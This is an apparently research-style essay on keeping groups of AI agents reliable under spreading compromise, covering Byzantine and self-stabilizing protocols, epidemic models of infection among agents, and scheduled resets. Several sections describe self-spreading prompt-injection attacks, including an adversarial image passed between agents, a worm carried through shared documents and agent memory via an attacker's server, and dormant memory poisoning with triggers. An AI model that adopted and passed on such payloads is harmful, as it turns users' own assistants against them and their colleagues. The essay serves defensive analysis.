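The mobile models have a fixed number of intruders, even with the leftover corruption included. Ostrovsky and Yung's attacker has t pebbles and must take one off a machine to put it on another. Bonnet and colleagues describe a situation where, as soon as someone repairs a faulty node, another becomes compromised. Buhrman's intruders travel with messages and leave the sender when they do. The 2026 protocol with several leaders also assumes a constant limit on moving crashes.

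An infected agent keeps its own copy of the payload when it sends it to another agent. The table compares this kind of spread with a moving intruder in the group of 31, starting from one faulty agent. In the first two rows, a single intruder moves to a new agent every round. In the last row, each infected agent infects one clean agent per round until no clean agents are left, and no infected agent is cleaned.

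| Agents that are wrong after this many rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One intruder moves, and cured nodes recover after one round | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One intruder moves, and cured nodes never recover | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| The infection copies itself | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |

The intruder that leaves permanent damage takes ten rounds to exceed the limit of ten, while the copying infection takes four. Doubling is a conservative assumption when every agent writes to all the others, since one message could infect many of them.

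The number of infected agents stays constant only if one agent is cleaned for every new infection. The mobile models build this balance into the definition of the intruder, but in a group of AI agents the operator has to achieve it, and cleaning a fixed number of agents per round may not be enough. Suppose each infected agent infects one other per round, and the operator then cleans one agent. If one agent is infected at the start, the number stays at one, but if two are, it grows to 3, 5, 9 and then 17 over the next four rounds.

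## Self-stabilization: recovering from any corrupted state

Suppose the infection has reached 17 of the 31 agents when the operator notices and removes the payload from all of them. No agent is faulty any more, but a protocol designed to tolerate ten faulty agents still gives no guarantee. The agents may have recorded different votes or disagree about which round they are in, and the protocol may have no step that repairs this. A self-stabilizing system can recover from this situation because it reaches correct behaviour from any starting state and then maintains it.

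### Convergence and closure

Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, introduced the idea for machines that can each see only their neighbours, although the property that matters belongs to the whole group. He called a state of the group legitimate if it has that property. In the designs he knew of, a group that once got into an illegitimate state could stay there forever, and usually did. For more than a year it had been an open question whether any non-trivial system could avoid this. (A system is trivially self-stabilizing if every state counts as legitimate.)

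Later papers, such as *The R(1)W(1) Communication Model for Self-Stabilizing Distributed Algorithms* (2025), split the definition into two properties:

- Convergence: from any illegitimate state, the system eventually reaches a legitimate one.
- Closure: from a legitimate state, every possible step leads to another legitimate state.

The definition of self-stabilization allows any starting state, no matter whether a power cut, a bug or an attack caused it.

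### A ring of four machines

Dijkstra's first example is a ring of machines that pass round a token, which could stand for permission to write to a shared file. A state is legitimate if exactly one machine has a token. With four machines, numbered 0 to 3, each stores a number from 0 to 3 and can read the number of its left neighbour. Machine 0's left neighbour is machine 3. The token isn't a separate object, because a machine works out from the two numbers whether it has one:

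- Machine 0 has a token if its number equals its left neighbour's. It acts by adding 1 to its number, going back to 0 after 3.
- Any other machine has a token if its number differs from its left neighbour's. It acts by copying that neighbour's number.

A scheduler picks which token holder acts next, and the ring has to recover whatever the scheduler picks. Here is one run from a corrupted state in which all four machines have a token:

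| Step | Numbers in machines 0, 1, 2, 3 | Machines with a token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Machine 0 acts | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Machine 3 acts | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Machine 2 acts | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Machine 1 acts | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 3 |
| Machine 3 acts | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Machine 2 acts | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 3 |
| Machine 3 acts | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

One token remains after five moves, and it then travels round the ring forever.

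This happens from any starting state. There is always at least one token, because if machines 1 to 3 have none, all four numbers are equal and machine 0 has one. Only machine 0 introduces new numbers, and it must eventually act, because the others would otherwise copy its number until they all held it, which would give machine 0 a token. Machines 1 to 3 start with at most three different numbers, so they lack at least one of the four possible numbers. Machine 0 reaches a missing number after at most three moves. It can't act again until that number has travelled through machines 1 and 2 to machine 3, and by then every machine holds it, so only machine 0 has a token.

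According to *Self-Stabilization and Recovery*, lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, a ring of n machines needs at most 3n rounds to stabilize if all the machines act at once in each round. For this ring, that is 12 rounds. Dijkstra said the crucial discovery was that the machines in a ring could not all be identical. Here, machine 0 differs from the others.

### How this differs from Byzantine tolerance

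Tixeuil (2009), in *Self-stabilizing Algorithms*, contrasts self-stabilizing algorithms with robust ones, which include the Byzantine-tolerant protocols of the earlier sections.

| | Byzantine-tolerant protocol | Self-stabilizing algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members that may go wrong | At most f | All of them |
| How long faults may last | Forever | They must stop, or pause for long enough to let the system recover |
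| Results in the meantime | Correct | Possibly wrong |
| Programs that must be intact | Those of the correct members | Everyone's, once the faults stop |

In the table of moves, several machines have permission to write at the same time until the fifth move. Tixeuil calls this kind of system non-masking, because its users see the effects of the faults for a while. He considers this acceptable for routing messages through a network, where a short interruption does little harm, but not for air traffic control. Agents that approve payments are closer to air traffic control, since the system's later recovery doesn't bring the money back. The machines also can't tell when recovery is complete, because each one sees only two of the four numbers and can't tell whether others also have a token.

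A single vote can't be self-stabilizing. The Max Planck notes prove that a self-stabilizing algorithm never terminates, unless each member has one output that is always correct. A fault could leave a finished member with a wrong result in its memory, which it would never revise. The members have to keep recomputing the result from inputs that faults can't change. The group of 31 would have to keep the supplier's original request in a read-only store and repeatedly decide from it, instead of trusting a note that says the group approved the request.

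The notes give a general method for making an algorithm self-stabilizing. If the algorithm takes R rounds, each member runs R copies of it, one for each round, and keeps sending the messages from every copy. Correct first-round messages produce correct second-round messages, and so on, until the final result is right after R steps. The method works only for deterministic algorithms, because a randomised one would keep changing its output. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent that reconsiders a request may change its vote even though nothing is wrong.

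### Recovering while some members stay Byzantine

Byzantine members make recovery much harder, because the others can't tell a traitor from an honest member with bad data. Researchers first solved this problem for clocks. In digital clock synchronization, all members receive a regular beat and must hold the same counter, which goes up by one each time. Ben-Or, Dolev and Hoch (2008), in *Fast Self-Stabilizing Byzantine Tolerant Digital Clock Synchronization*, trace the first solution to Shlomi Dolev and Jennifer Welch. It tolerates f faulty members out of n for any f below n/3, but its expected recovery time grows in proportion to 2^(2(n − f)), which is about 4.4 trillion for 31 members with ten faulty.

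Ben-Or and colleagues reduced this to an average number of beats that doesn't grow with the group. Their building block is a clock that alternates between 0 and 1. In a group of 31, each member sends its number to the others. If a member sees the same number from at least 21 members, it switches to the other number, and otherwise it blanks its own. A shared coin flip then decides whether members count blank messages as 0 or 1 in the next beat.

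Once the 21 correct members all hold the same number, each receives at least 21 copies of it, so they switch together whatever the other ten send. Before that, suppose the coin comes out the same for everyone. Correct members can't then switch to different numbers, because each number would need reports from at least eleven correct members, and there are only 21. Some correct members hold one number and the rest are blank. When a later flip matches that number, the blank messages count towards it and all the correct members agree.

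In *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Agreement*, Daliot and Dolev (2009) solve the problem for agreement on a value that one member sends out. Any number of members may be Byzantine for a time, and messages may be lost or altered. Once n − f members are correct and messages arrive on time, the group recovers and can agree within a number of rounds proportional to the actual number of faults. Members delete every value or message older than a fixed age, so records of messages that nobody sent eventually disappear. A repaired member doesn't count as correct until it has had time to do this and to exchange information with the others. Agents' memory files work against this deletion because they keep old records.

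*Optimal Self-Stabilizing Mobile Byzantine-Tolerant Regular Register with bounded timestamps* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2016) adds moving intruders to self-stabilization. Its servers store a value that one client writes and others read, and a server doesn't detect when an intruder leaves it. All intruders move at once, at regular intervals. If the interval is twice the longest message delay, the system needs 6f + 1 servers to tolerate f intruders, so 31 servers can tolerate five. If the interval equals the longest delay, the system needs 8f + 1, so 31 servers can tolerate only three.

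With five intruders and the longer interval, each server regularly broadcasts its stored values and keeps only those that at least eleven servers report, because five occupied and five cured servers can produce at most ten copies of a false value. A temporary fault may also corrupt every server's data at once. After such faults stop, the storage works properly again by the time ten writes are complete. The writer numbers its writes from 0 to 12 and then starts again at 0. Without this wrap-around, a corrupted server could hold an enormous number and ignore genuine writes as out of date until the writer's count caught up.

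More than f members may be faulty for a while, but all of these systems need the number to fall to f or below and stay there until recovery is complete. Ben-Or and colleagues treat n and f as "part of the 'code'", so faults can't change them. In the group of 31, at least 21 agents must be clean for the agreement protocol to start recovering. If eleven agents remain infected, or the payload reinfects agents as fast as the operator cleans them, recovery may never start.

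Recovery also relies on members reading each other's messages. A cured server can safely accept a value that eleven others report, because the value can't change its program. But agents that repaired their memories from each other's free-text notes could reinfect themselves.

### Which part of an agent is its program?

The Max Planck notes require that faults not change the members' program or hardware, because otherwise a single flipped bit could make a node stop running the algorithm. Tixeuil's model likewise includes constants that a process can read but not update.

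In the ring of four, for example, only machine 2 has a token after the fifth move, and it should copy the 1 from machine 1. If a fault has changed its rule to "keep your number", it never copies the 1, and no other machine can act. The ring is then stuck permanently, even though a correct run can produce every number in it.

An agent that can rewrite its own instruction files breaks this assumption, because a payload in one of those files changes the agent's program even though the software stores the file as ordinary data.

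Making the file read-only removes that route, but it doesn't fully restore the classical assumption. A corrupted variable in an ordinary program may produce a wrong answer, but it doesn't change the code that reads it, whereas text from memory can change how a language model behaves. *SMSR* (2026), a proposed defence for agent memory, points out that the model follows entries retrieved from memory as examples, and concludes that "data IS instructions" in such a system. It cites an earlier attack, MINJA, that planted entries in shared memory about 98% of the time with GPT-4 and Claude models. Those results don't show how often the attack would work on current models, but an agent whose instruction file is intact can still have conflicting instructions in its memory.

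A fixed format for everything agents store, like the one the RTW-A defence uses for new memories, could restore the assumption. Alternatively, the self-stabilizing algorithm could run in ordinary software and take the agents' answers as inputs. It would then repair the group's record of who voted for what, but an infected agent could still submit a bad vote.

*Towards Self-Stabilizing Operating Systems* (Dolev and Yagel, 2008) describes one approach that periodically reinstalls the whole operating system, and another that reinstalls only the executable part and tests whether the remaining data meets set conditions. *Stabilization enabling technology* describes putting a watchdog, a simple device that forces a reset, outside the processor. Restoring an agent's instruction files from a copy the agent can't reach is like reinstalling the executable part. The agent's memory has no master copy,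 so software would have to test it against set conditions.

### What counts as a legitimate state

Anyone who can see the whole ring can check whether its state is legitimate by counting its tokens. To define a legitimate state for 31 agents, a designer needs an equally clear test that covers text, memory and behaviour.

Checking only the stored text can miss a corrupted state. *MemPoison* (2026) describes planted memories that lie dormant until a later request contains a trigger. Until then, the agent behaves normally and its memory may look fine. If the designer counts that state as legitimate, closure fails, because the triggering request makes the agent misbehave. If the definition of a legitimate state excludes any memory that could cause harm under some future request, nobody knows how to check whether a state meets it.

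*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) suggests a standard for agents that share memory: their histories can differ, but their beliefs, references to evidence and limits on risky actions must be compatible. The paper also points out that restoring a database leaves reasoning based on the old data in a model's context, and proposes removing the poisoned premises from there too. This standard is closer to what a group needs than comparing files, but software still has to decide whether two beliefs expressed in ordinary language are compatible. If a language model decides, the text it judges may influence it.

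A more practical definition of a legitimate state would cover actions instead of beliefs. *ProbGuard* (2025) models an agent and its environment as a system that moves at random between states, each described by the values of certain variables. A designer could call a state legitimate if, for example, nobody has paid an unapproved supplier and the instruction files match the master copy. *Agent libOS* (2026) lets an agent's prompts and skills change while fixed software decides which resources it may use. Its authors say this doesn't prove that the agent will reason safely, only that the software limits its effects. A group could meet a definition based on actions while infected agents keep passing on the payload.

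Randomness also weakens closure. If a healthy group has a one in a thousand chance of leaving the legitimate states in each round, it has a 63% chance of leaving them at least once in 1,000 rounds. Ben-Or's clock uses randomness only to recover, so once the correct members agree, they are certain to stay in step.

### Work on agents in 2025 and 2026

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply self-stabilization in Dijkstra's sense to language-model agents. Research on the classical theory continues. Several projects build agents that can repair themselves, but these projects don't prove recovery from every state.

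Some of this work leaves the repair to the model. *When to Intervene?* (2026) measured how often agents corrected their own errors without help. They corrected 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in desktop tasks and 66 of 201 (32.8%) in web tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its desktop errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 45.6%, and recovery typically took two steps. These rates fall short of convergence, which would require every error to disappear eventually. The errors were also ordinary mistakes, which an agent has reason to correct, whereas an infected agent may treat the payload as its task.

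Other systems leave repair to software around the model. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), a controller looks for signs of failure, classifies the likely cause, picks a repair and checks the result. With the same repair budget, this worked better than retrying or replanning the whole task. But the experiments covered only some kinds of fault, and a controller can't repair a failure it doesn't detect. *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes restoring an earlier checkpoint and rerunning the task from there. This has the same weakness as restoring a backup of an agent's memory.

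The closest formal results come from control theory. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (Itkin, 2026) studies groups in which some agents check and correct the others. It predicts that a group can swing back and forth instead of settling if correction is too strong or too late, and experiments with five open models matched this prediction. The swings disappeared when agents answered factual questions they could check against evidence, because the group kept the correct answer once it reached it. This resembles closure, but only for tasks of this kind.

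*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, treats a model's error as an outside disturbance and uses standard tools to show that the system stays within limits if the disturbance does. It is reasonable to assume a limited disturbance when a model makes small mistakes while steering a machine, but a payload that replaces an agent's goal isn't a small disturbance, and each agent that adopts it can disturb others.

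## Epidemic thresholds and the share of agents infected

Recovery requires the number of faulty agents to fall back to f or below. Whether it does depends on how fast infected agents infect others and how fast the operator cleans them. Epidemiologists use the corresponding rates for a disease to predict whether it dies out or settles at a steady level, and researchers have started to apply their equations to groups of AI agents.

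### Two rates and a threshold

The transmission rate, β (beta), is the number of new infections that one infected agent causes per cycle when all the others are clean. A cycle can be any fixed period, such as a round of messages or a day. The clearance rate, γ (gamma), is the share of infected agents that the operator cleans per cycle. In the simplest model, each agent is equally likely to contact any other, and a cleaned agent can catch the payload again immediately.

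An agent stays infected for 1/γ cycles on average, so it infects β/γ others while nearly all the rest are clean. This ratio is the reproduction number, R. If β is 0.4 and γ is 0.2, an agent stays infected for five cycles on average and infects two others, so R = 2.

As the payload spreads, more of the messages that carry it go to agents that already have it. If i is the infected share of the group, only a share 1 − i of the messages reach clean agents. The infected share therefore changes each cycle by

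β i (1 − i) − γ i.

It stops changing when new infections and cleanings balance, which happens when β(1 − i) = γ, or

i = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 1/R.

With R = 2, half the group (15 to 16 of the 31 agents) is infected in the long run, whether the outbreak started with one infected agent or with all 31. If R is below 1, the operator cleans agents faster than the payload can infect new ones, and the infection dies out.

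R doesn't determine how fast an infection spreads. A payload with β = 0.004 and γ = 0.002 also has R = 2, but the number of infected agents initially grows by 0.2% per cycle instead of 20%, so it doubles about every 350 cycles instead of every 3.5. A vote that takes ten cycles could finish long before the slow payload affected it.

### What a fixed bound requires of R

A protocol that tolerates a given fraction of faulty members needs the long-run infected share to stay below that fraction, which by the formula puts a limit on R.

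| Protocol | Infected share must stay below | R must stay below | f for 31 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote counted by a trusted program (n > 2f) | 1/2 | 2 | 15 |
| Byzantine agreement, same faulty members throughout (n > 3f) | 1/3 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Moving intruders, Garay's model (n > 4f) | 1/4 | 1.33 | 7 |
| Moving intruders, Bonnet's model (n > 5f) | 1/5 | 1.25 | 6 |
| Moving intruders, Sasaki's model (n > 6f) | 1/6 | 1.2 | 5 |

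These limits leave little room above the threshold. At R = 1 the infection dies out, but a 50% increase in the transmission rate brings the infected share to one third. An operator who can't keep R below 1 would need to keep it below 1.5 to stay within the one-third bound.

Even inside the band, the long-run share is only an average. Suppose infections and cleanings in the group of 31 happen at random, and a new poisoned document arrives whenever the operator cleans the last infected agent. The number of infected agents then exceeds ten for the following share of the time:

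| R | Long-run number infected, from the formula | Share of the time with more than ten infected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 1.2 | 5.2 | 8% |
| 1.4 | 8.9 | 24% |

At R = 1.4, the formula gives fewer than ten infected agents, but about a quarter of the time the agreement protocol has no guarantee.

The operator could do better by making each cleaned agent immune, for instance with a warning that works against this payload. The infection then runs out of agents to infect. When nearly all agents start clean, the largest share infected at once is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, a standard formula given in *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks* (Rozan, Simoy and colleagues, 2025). At R = 2 this peak is 15%, compared with a permanent 50% without immunity, and it stays below one third until R reaches about 3.3. But at R = 2 about 80% of the agents still catch the payload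 at some point, and the warning may not work against the attacker's next payload.

### Outbreaks below the threshold

An infection with R below 1 dies out, but not immediately. One seed infects R others on average, these infect R² more, and so on, for a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

At R = 0.8 the total number of infected agents is five, including the seed, and at R = 0.9 it is ten. Only two or three of the five may be infected at the same time. The total still matters if each agent keeps false notes in its memory after the operator removes the payload.

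The average of five also hides large differences between outbreaks. In a large population with random infections and cleanings, 56% of seeds at R = 0.8 infect nobody, while about 10% of outbreaks reach more than ten agents. (A group of 31 would see somewhat fewer large outbreaks, because some messages go to agents that are already infected.)

A dangerous payload can also look harmless by chance. In the same model, an outbreak with R above 1 still dies out with probability 1/R. At R = 2, half of all seeds die out, and three seeds in a row do so one time in eight. If three poisoned documents fail to spread, that is only weak evidence that a fourth will fail too.

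An average R below 1 can also hide a payload that infects nearly every agent. If nine out of ten payloads don't spread at all and the tenth has R = 8, the average R is 0.8, but the tenth would infect 27 of the 31 agents in the long run. The operator needs to know R for the most infectious payload the attacker can find.

### A million agents that read images

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of equation for agents that can read images. In each round of their simulation, the agents form random pairs, and one agent in each pair questions the other. The questioner picks an image from its album of recent images to send with the question, and the answerer adds it to its own album. The researchers slightly altered an ordinary picture so that agents would pick it whatever the conversation was about and respond to it with a harmful sentence the researchers had chosen.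 An agent recovers when newer images push the picture out of its album.

Their growth equation for c, the share of agents carrying the picture, is

dc/dt = β c (1 − c)/2 − γ c.

Here β is the probability that a questioner with the picture passes it to a clean answerer. Only questioners can infect, and an agent is a questioner only half the time, so the transmission rate as defined above is β/2 and R is β/(2γ). Gu and colleagues find a long-run infected share of 1 − 2γ/β, which is again 1 − 1/R. They also prove that a defence contains the infection if it lowers β to 2γ or less, which is the same as an R of at most 1. They left open how to build such a defence.

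With 256 agents, typically about 98% were giving the harmful response by round 24, which implies R was at least 50 if the formula holds. Shrinking the album from ten images to two made agents lose the picture sooner. In one setting this cut the infected share at round 16 from 78% to 54%, but the share still passed 90% by about round 23, so R was at least ten.

In Gu and colleagues' best-known run, nearly all of a million agents became infected before round 32. To save computing time, they planted the picture in 1,024 agents at the start instead of one. According to their equation, starting from a single agent would have taken about 14 more rounds. Going from a million agents to a billion would also add about 14, because the time grows with the logarithm of the group's size.

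The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, and the attack depended on an image computed for such models. In the same setup, written instructions to spread the harmful text infected no agents. These infection rates are therefore weak evidence about text payloads or current models.

### A projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang and colleagues used a similar model to project how their worm, AgentWorm, might spread through 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each agent contacts five others per cycle, and multiplied five by the success rates from their experiments. This gives 2.0 new infections per cycle for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of their five models, and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5, the least resistant. They also assumed that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. After converting these figures to continuous rates, they got an R of 21 to 32 and a long-run infected share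 of 95% to 97%. (Dividing the rates without converting them would give an R of 40 to 84.)

The 5% clearance rate is a guess at the effect of occasional manual checks, since the restart trials tested only whether agents remove the payload themselves. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rate of 50%, which would require operators to find half of all infected agents every cycle. The infected share was still 37% to 58%, so the group would exceed the one-third limit even with the most resistant model.

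The 50% result depends on how it is calculated. Counting infections cycle by cycle, without converting the rates, gives 60% to 66% if operators clean only agents infected in earlier cycles, and 34% to 48% if they also clean those infected in the current cycle. All of these figures are above one third, though the lowest is only slightly above it.

The number of contacts matters as much as the clearance rate. With the average success rate of 63% and a clearance rate of 50%, the infection died out when each agent contacted one other agent per cycle. With two contacts, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a long-run infected share of about 15%.

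Their success rate could be too low for this purpose because it counts only trials in which the attacker's task also ran after a restart. Kimi-K2.5 passed the payload on in 55% of trials but completed all the steps in 40%.

The estimate could also be too high. The attacker could retry in a quiet test channel, but a real channel has other messages competing for the agent's attention and people who may notice a strange request. Zhang and colleagues also expect slower spread outside the laboratory.

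### Infection through documents that people exchange

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures how prompt infections spread through shared documents among personal assistants that never communicate directly. The Copilot for Word worm also spread through shared documents. Each assistant has its own memory file and works only when its user asks it to read, write or edit something. An assistant that reads a poisoned report may save the payload in its memory, then copy it into an unrelated document it writes later. The user sends that document to a colleague, whose assistant reads it.

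In the main experiments, the payload instructs the assistant to upload every new document to the attacker's server, which inserts a complete fresh copy of the payload and sends the document back. The assistant has to retain only the attacker's goal and the instruction to use the server. The researchers argue that the assistant still does the copying, because it writes the goal and the upload command into the draft before calling the server. But the server also repairs any damage to the payload at each hop, and this form of the attack stops if the assistant's software blocks uploads to unknown addresses. OpenClaw, the software the assistants ran on, allows such uploads by default.

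The tests used 36 simulated workflows with 3 to 12 users, starting from one poisoned document. The assistants stored the attacker's goal and enough of the instructions to spread it in 32% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna, 37% with Kimi-K2.6, 71% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 73% with GPT-OSS-120B. The infection reached a second assistant in 57% of runs with Luna and 93% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For security-critical goals, such as bypassing alerts or installing a login key, the share with Luna fell to 22%.

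They then ran three workflows with 30 users each, starting from three poisoned documents. The share of assistants infected was 60% to 80% with Luna, 77% to 97% with Kimi-K2.6, and 90% to 100% with the other two models. The longest chain had eight hops.

A group of 30 can tolerate up to nine Byzantine members. These runs lasted just over 50 steps, and by step 20 an average of about eight assistants were infected in the runs with Luna and 11 to 13 in the runs with the other models. The assistants weren't voting on anything, but a protocol among them would have lost its fault-tolerance guarantee before the middle of the run with three of the four models.

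### Why the measured R predicts too small an outbreak

From the logs, the researchers worked out which assistant infected which, and calculated R for two periods.

| Model | R for assistants infected by step 15 | R for those infected in steps 16 to 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 |

The formula 1 − 1/R gives a long-run infected share of 24% for Luna's early R of 1.32, but the actual share was 60% to 80%. The formula assumes that an operator cleans agents, and nobody did in this experiment. The assistants' memories also kept the payload with no measurable loss over 15 steps. R later fell below 1 because there were fewer clean assistants left to infect and less time left in the run, so a low R late in an outbreak doesn't show that the outbreak is under control.

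These figures are rough because each early R comes from only 19 to 30 infected assistants, and one assistant that infected 19 others raises Kimi's figure. The researchers also had to guess the source of each infection from the last suspect document the infected assistant had read.

About 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three that infected the most others infected 19, 16 and 12, and each one's documents had the most readers in its run. Luna was an exception, since none of its assistants infected more than three others.

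Rozan and colleagues explain that, for the same average number of contacts, uneven contacts raise R because well-connected members are both more likely to catch an infection and able to pass it to more others. If everyone has four contacts, their formula gives an R three times the ratio of the per-contact infection rate to the clearance rate. If half have two contacts and half have six, the average is still four, but R is four times that ratio. A model that assumes equal contacts would underestimate R when contacts are uneven.

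Uneven spreading also makes outbreaks harder to predict. Assuming the pooled early R of 1.66 from the 30-user runs and an unlimited supply of clean assistants, about a third of outbreaks that start from one infected assistant would die out if all infected assistants were equally infectious. With the unevenness the researchers measured, nearly two thirds would die out, but the rest can spread through one widely read document.

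### Documents as a reservoir

In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a seed assistant read its poisoned document and didn't adopt the payload. The document stayed in circulation and later infected three other assistants that read it. Those three and the assistants downstream of them made up 25 of the 28 infections in that run. In another run, a chain of infections stopped for 23 steps and then resumed through documents that assistants in the chain had written earlier.

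The simple model has no place for these documents, because it assumes that cleaning an agent ends its contribution to the outbreak. One remedy is to calculate R in two stages:

R = (infected documents an agent writes before it is clean) × (agents each document infects before someone removes it).

If an infected agent writes three infected documents and each document infects half an agent on average, R is 1.5. Cleaning agents twice as fast halves the number of documents each infected agent writes and lowers R to 0.75. But if nobody removes the documents, each one can keep infecting agents for as long as agents read it, and faster cleaning may not bring R below 1.

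The researchers also tested a small classifier to keep the payload out of memory. It checked whether a memory contained instructions from someone other than the user, and flagged all 104 infected memories from the main attack and 4 of 24 legitimate instructions. It missed most false beliefs stored without any instruction, but these don't spread.

### Without the attacker's server

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also reports a version in which the assistants must carry and copy the whole payload themselves. The researchers tested it on only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 of the small workflows with two runs each. The payload fully infected 21% of assistants. It infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, reached a second in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%.

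Most of the losses came from assistants that left the payload out of a new document altogether. At the first hop, 32% of the documents written by infected assistants lacked it, and about 65% did at the next two hops. The copies that got through were mostly accurate, and 72% to 80% of them kept the instruction to spread word for word.

The 21% average is below one third, but it includes the 62% of runs in which the payload infected nobody. In the other runs, an average of about 55% of the assistants became infected, though the groups were small, so a single infected assistant could be a large share. A designer who relied on the 21% would miss that the attack usually fails completely but, when it spreads, usually exceeds the one-third bound.

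The researchers call these results a lower bound because they put little effort into improving this version. They also used a different model from those in the main experiments, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show exactly how much the server adds.

### Groups that mix several models

Each document experiment used the same model for every assistant in a group, and the researchers tuned the payload to that model. A real group may contain several models. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adapts the next-generation matrix, a standard tool from epidemiology, to such groups. Each entry is the average number of agents running model A that an infected agent running model B infects before it recovers or the operator isolates it. R is the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which the infection eventually multiplies from one generation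 to the next.

For example, take two teams of equal size. One runs a model that adopts the payload in 90% of contacts, the other a model that does so in 10%. Each infected agent makes one contact before cleaning, and the expected number of infections depends on whom it contacts:

- If agents contact both teams equally, R is 0.5, and one seed leads to two infections in total.
- If agents contact only their own team, R is 0.9. A seed in the susceptible team leads to ten infections in total, and a seed in the resistant team to about 1.1.

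If each infected agent makes two contacts instead, R is 1 with mixed contacts and 1.8 with separate teams. With separate teams, the payload persists in 44% of the susceptible team, which is 22% of the whole group. Predicting this requires knowing who contacts whom, not just the average adoption rate of 50%.

Agents that are immune to the payload help in a simple way. If a share s of the group is immune and contacts are evenly mixed, the long-run infected share becomes

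i = 1 − s − 1/R,

where R is the value the payload would have without them. At R = 2, making just over one sixth of the agents immune brings the infected share below one third. At R = 21, the lowest value in Zhang and colleagues' projection, it takes 62%, or 20 of the 31 agents.

But an agent that is immune to one payload may not be immune to another. Gu and colleagues tested a group in which half the agents used LLaVA-1.5 and half used InstructBLIP, another model that reads images. They designed the picture to work on both models, and it infected almost all the agents. AgentWorm likewise succeeded against all five models in its trials, even the most resistant. Mixing models would therefore slow such a worm but not stop it, unless enough agents ran a model as resistant as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in the chain experiment.

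### Using laboratory rates elsewhere

Wu and colleagues warn against reading R from the success rate in a laboratory test, which covers only part of it. In their own experiment, they gave agents a record of unsafe work in progress, presented as the agents' own previous steps, and told them to continue. Across four setups, the agents carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of 20 scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The experiment measured adoption under quite artificial conditions, but not how often agents would encounter such a record, whether they would pass it on, or how soon they would recover.

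Resistance also depends on how hard the attacker searches for a working payload. The document researchers needed 109 test runs and $1.71 in model fees to find one for GPT-OSS-120B, but 4,002 runs and about $199 for Luna. Luna's results were close to zero for much of that search, and evaluators who stopped there would have judged it safe. The researchers abandoned a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. By then, the payload was reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time.

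The clearance rate is the least certain part of the calculation. It depended on album size in the image experiments, Zhang and colleagues assumed a value for it, and nobody cleaned the assistants in the document experiments. None of these studies measured how quickly a real operator notices an infected agent and removes the payload, so they can't be used to determine R for a supervised group.

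## Resetting agents on a schedule

Proactive recovery means restoring members of a group to a clean state on a schedule, whether or not anyone has detected a fault. Engineers developed it for ordinary servers, and parts of it carry over to agents. If an operator cleans agents only after noticing an infection, the clearance rate depends on how well the operator detects infections. A schedule removes that dependence. For example, if the operator resets every agent once every ten cycles, no agent stays infected for more than ten cycles, provided the reset removes the payload.

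### Programs that age and secrets that leak

Some programs go wrong slowly without any attacker, for example because they fail to release memory they have finished using. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed stopping such a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it "at a clean internal state". A server can restart when it is least busy, and a long calculation can restart from an earlier checkpoint. Restarts cause downtime, so Huang and colleagues also derived conditions for when a restart is worthwhile. They described using the method in an AT&T system that collected billing data.

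An agent's context ages in a similar way, because the model recalls it less accurately as it fills. Clearing the context solves that problem, but an attacker's changes to the agent's files survive. An orderly shutdown can even help the attacker. In the experiment with six programming agents, infected agents used their last turn before the wipe to write the payload's idea into memory.

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, also 1995) considers an attacker who breaks into servers one at a time. The servers hold pieces of a secret, such as a master key, and anyone with enough pieces can reconstruct it. An attacker could collect enough over several years, so the servers regularly replace the pieces without changing the secret.

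For example, suppose three servers share the secret 5 and any two pieces reveal it. The secret is the point where the line 5 + 3x crosses the vertical axis, and servers 1, 2 and 3 hold the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. To renew the pieces, the servers add a random line that passes through zero, such as 2x. The pieces become 10, 15 and 20, but the secret is still 5. An attacker who stole 8 from server 1 before the renewal and 15 from server 2 afterwards would draw a line through both and get 1, which is wrong. (The real scheme uses curves and modular arithmetic, and every server contributes to the random change, so no single server knows it.)

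If a secret must last five years and servers renew their pieces of it every week, an attacker has one week instead of five years to collect enough pieces. This works only if the attacker controls fewer than half the servers in each period and the servers erase their old pieces.

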